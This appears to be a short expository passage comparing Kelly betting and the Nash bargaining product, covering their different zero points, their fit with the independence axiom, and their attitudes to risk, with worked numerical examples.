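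Kelly betting and Nash's product also use different zero points, because Kelly betting uses total wealth, while Nash's product uses only the gains from a deal. A comment on *The Geometric Expectation* gives the example of a fair coin that pays $0.01 or $100. The geometric average of the payments is $1. But for someone who already has $1,000, the geometric average of their final wealth is $1,048.81, so the offer is worth almost $49 to them.

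*On The Independence Axiom* says this approach violates independence, because the right formula depends on whether gains compound or add. But a Kelly bettor obeys the axiom as long as gains compound and wealth stays above zero, because the bettor ranks all lotteries by the average of the same function, ln(wealth).

Kelly betting also treats risk differently from Nash's product. A Kelly bettor prefers a guaranteed wealth of 4 to an even chance of 1 or 7, because ln 4 is 1.39 and the average logarithm of the gamble is 0.97. If 1, 4 and 7 are instead utilities that Ana and Ben both receive, Nash's product is the same for both options, because Ana and Ben each average 4 either way.
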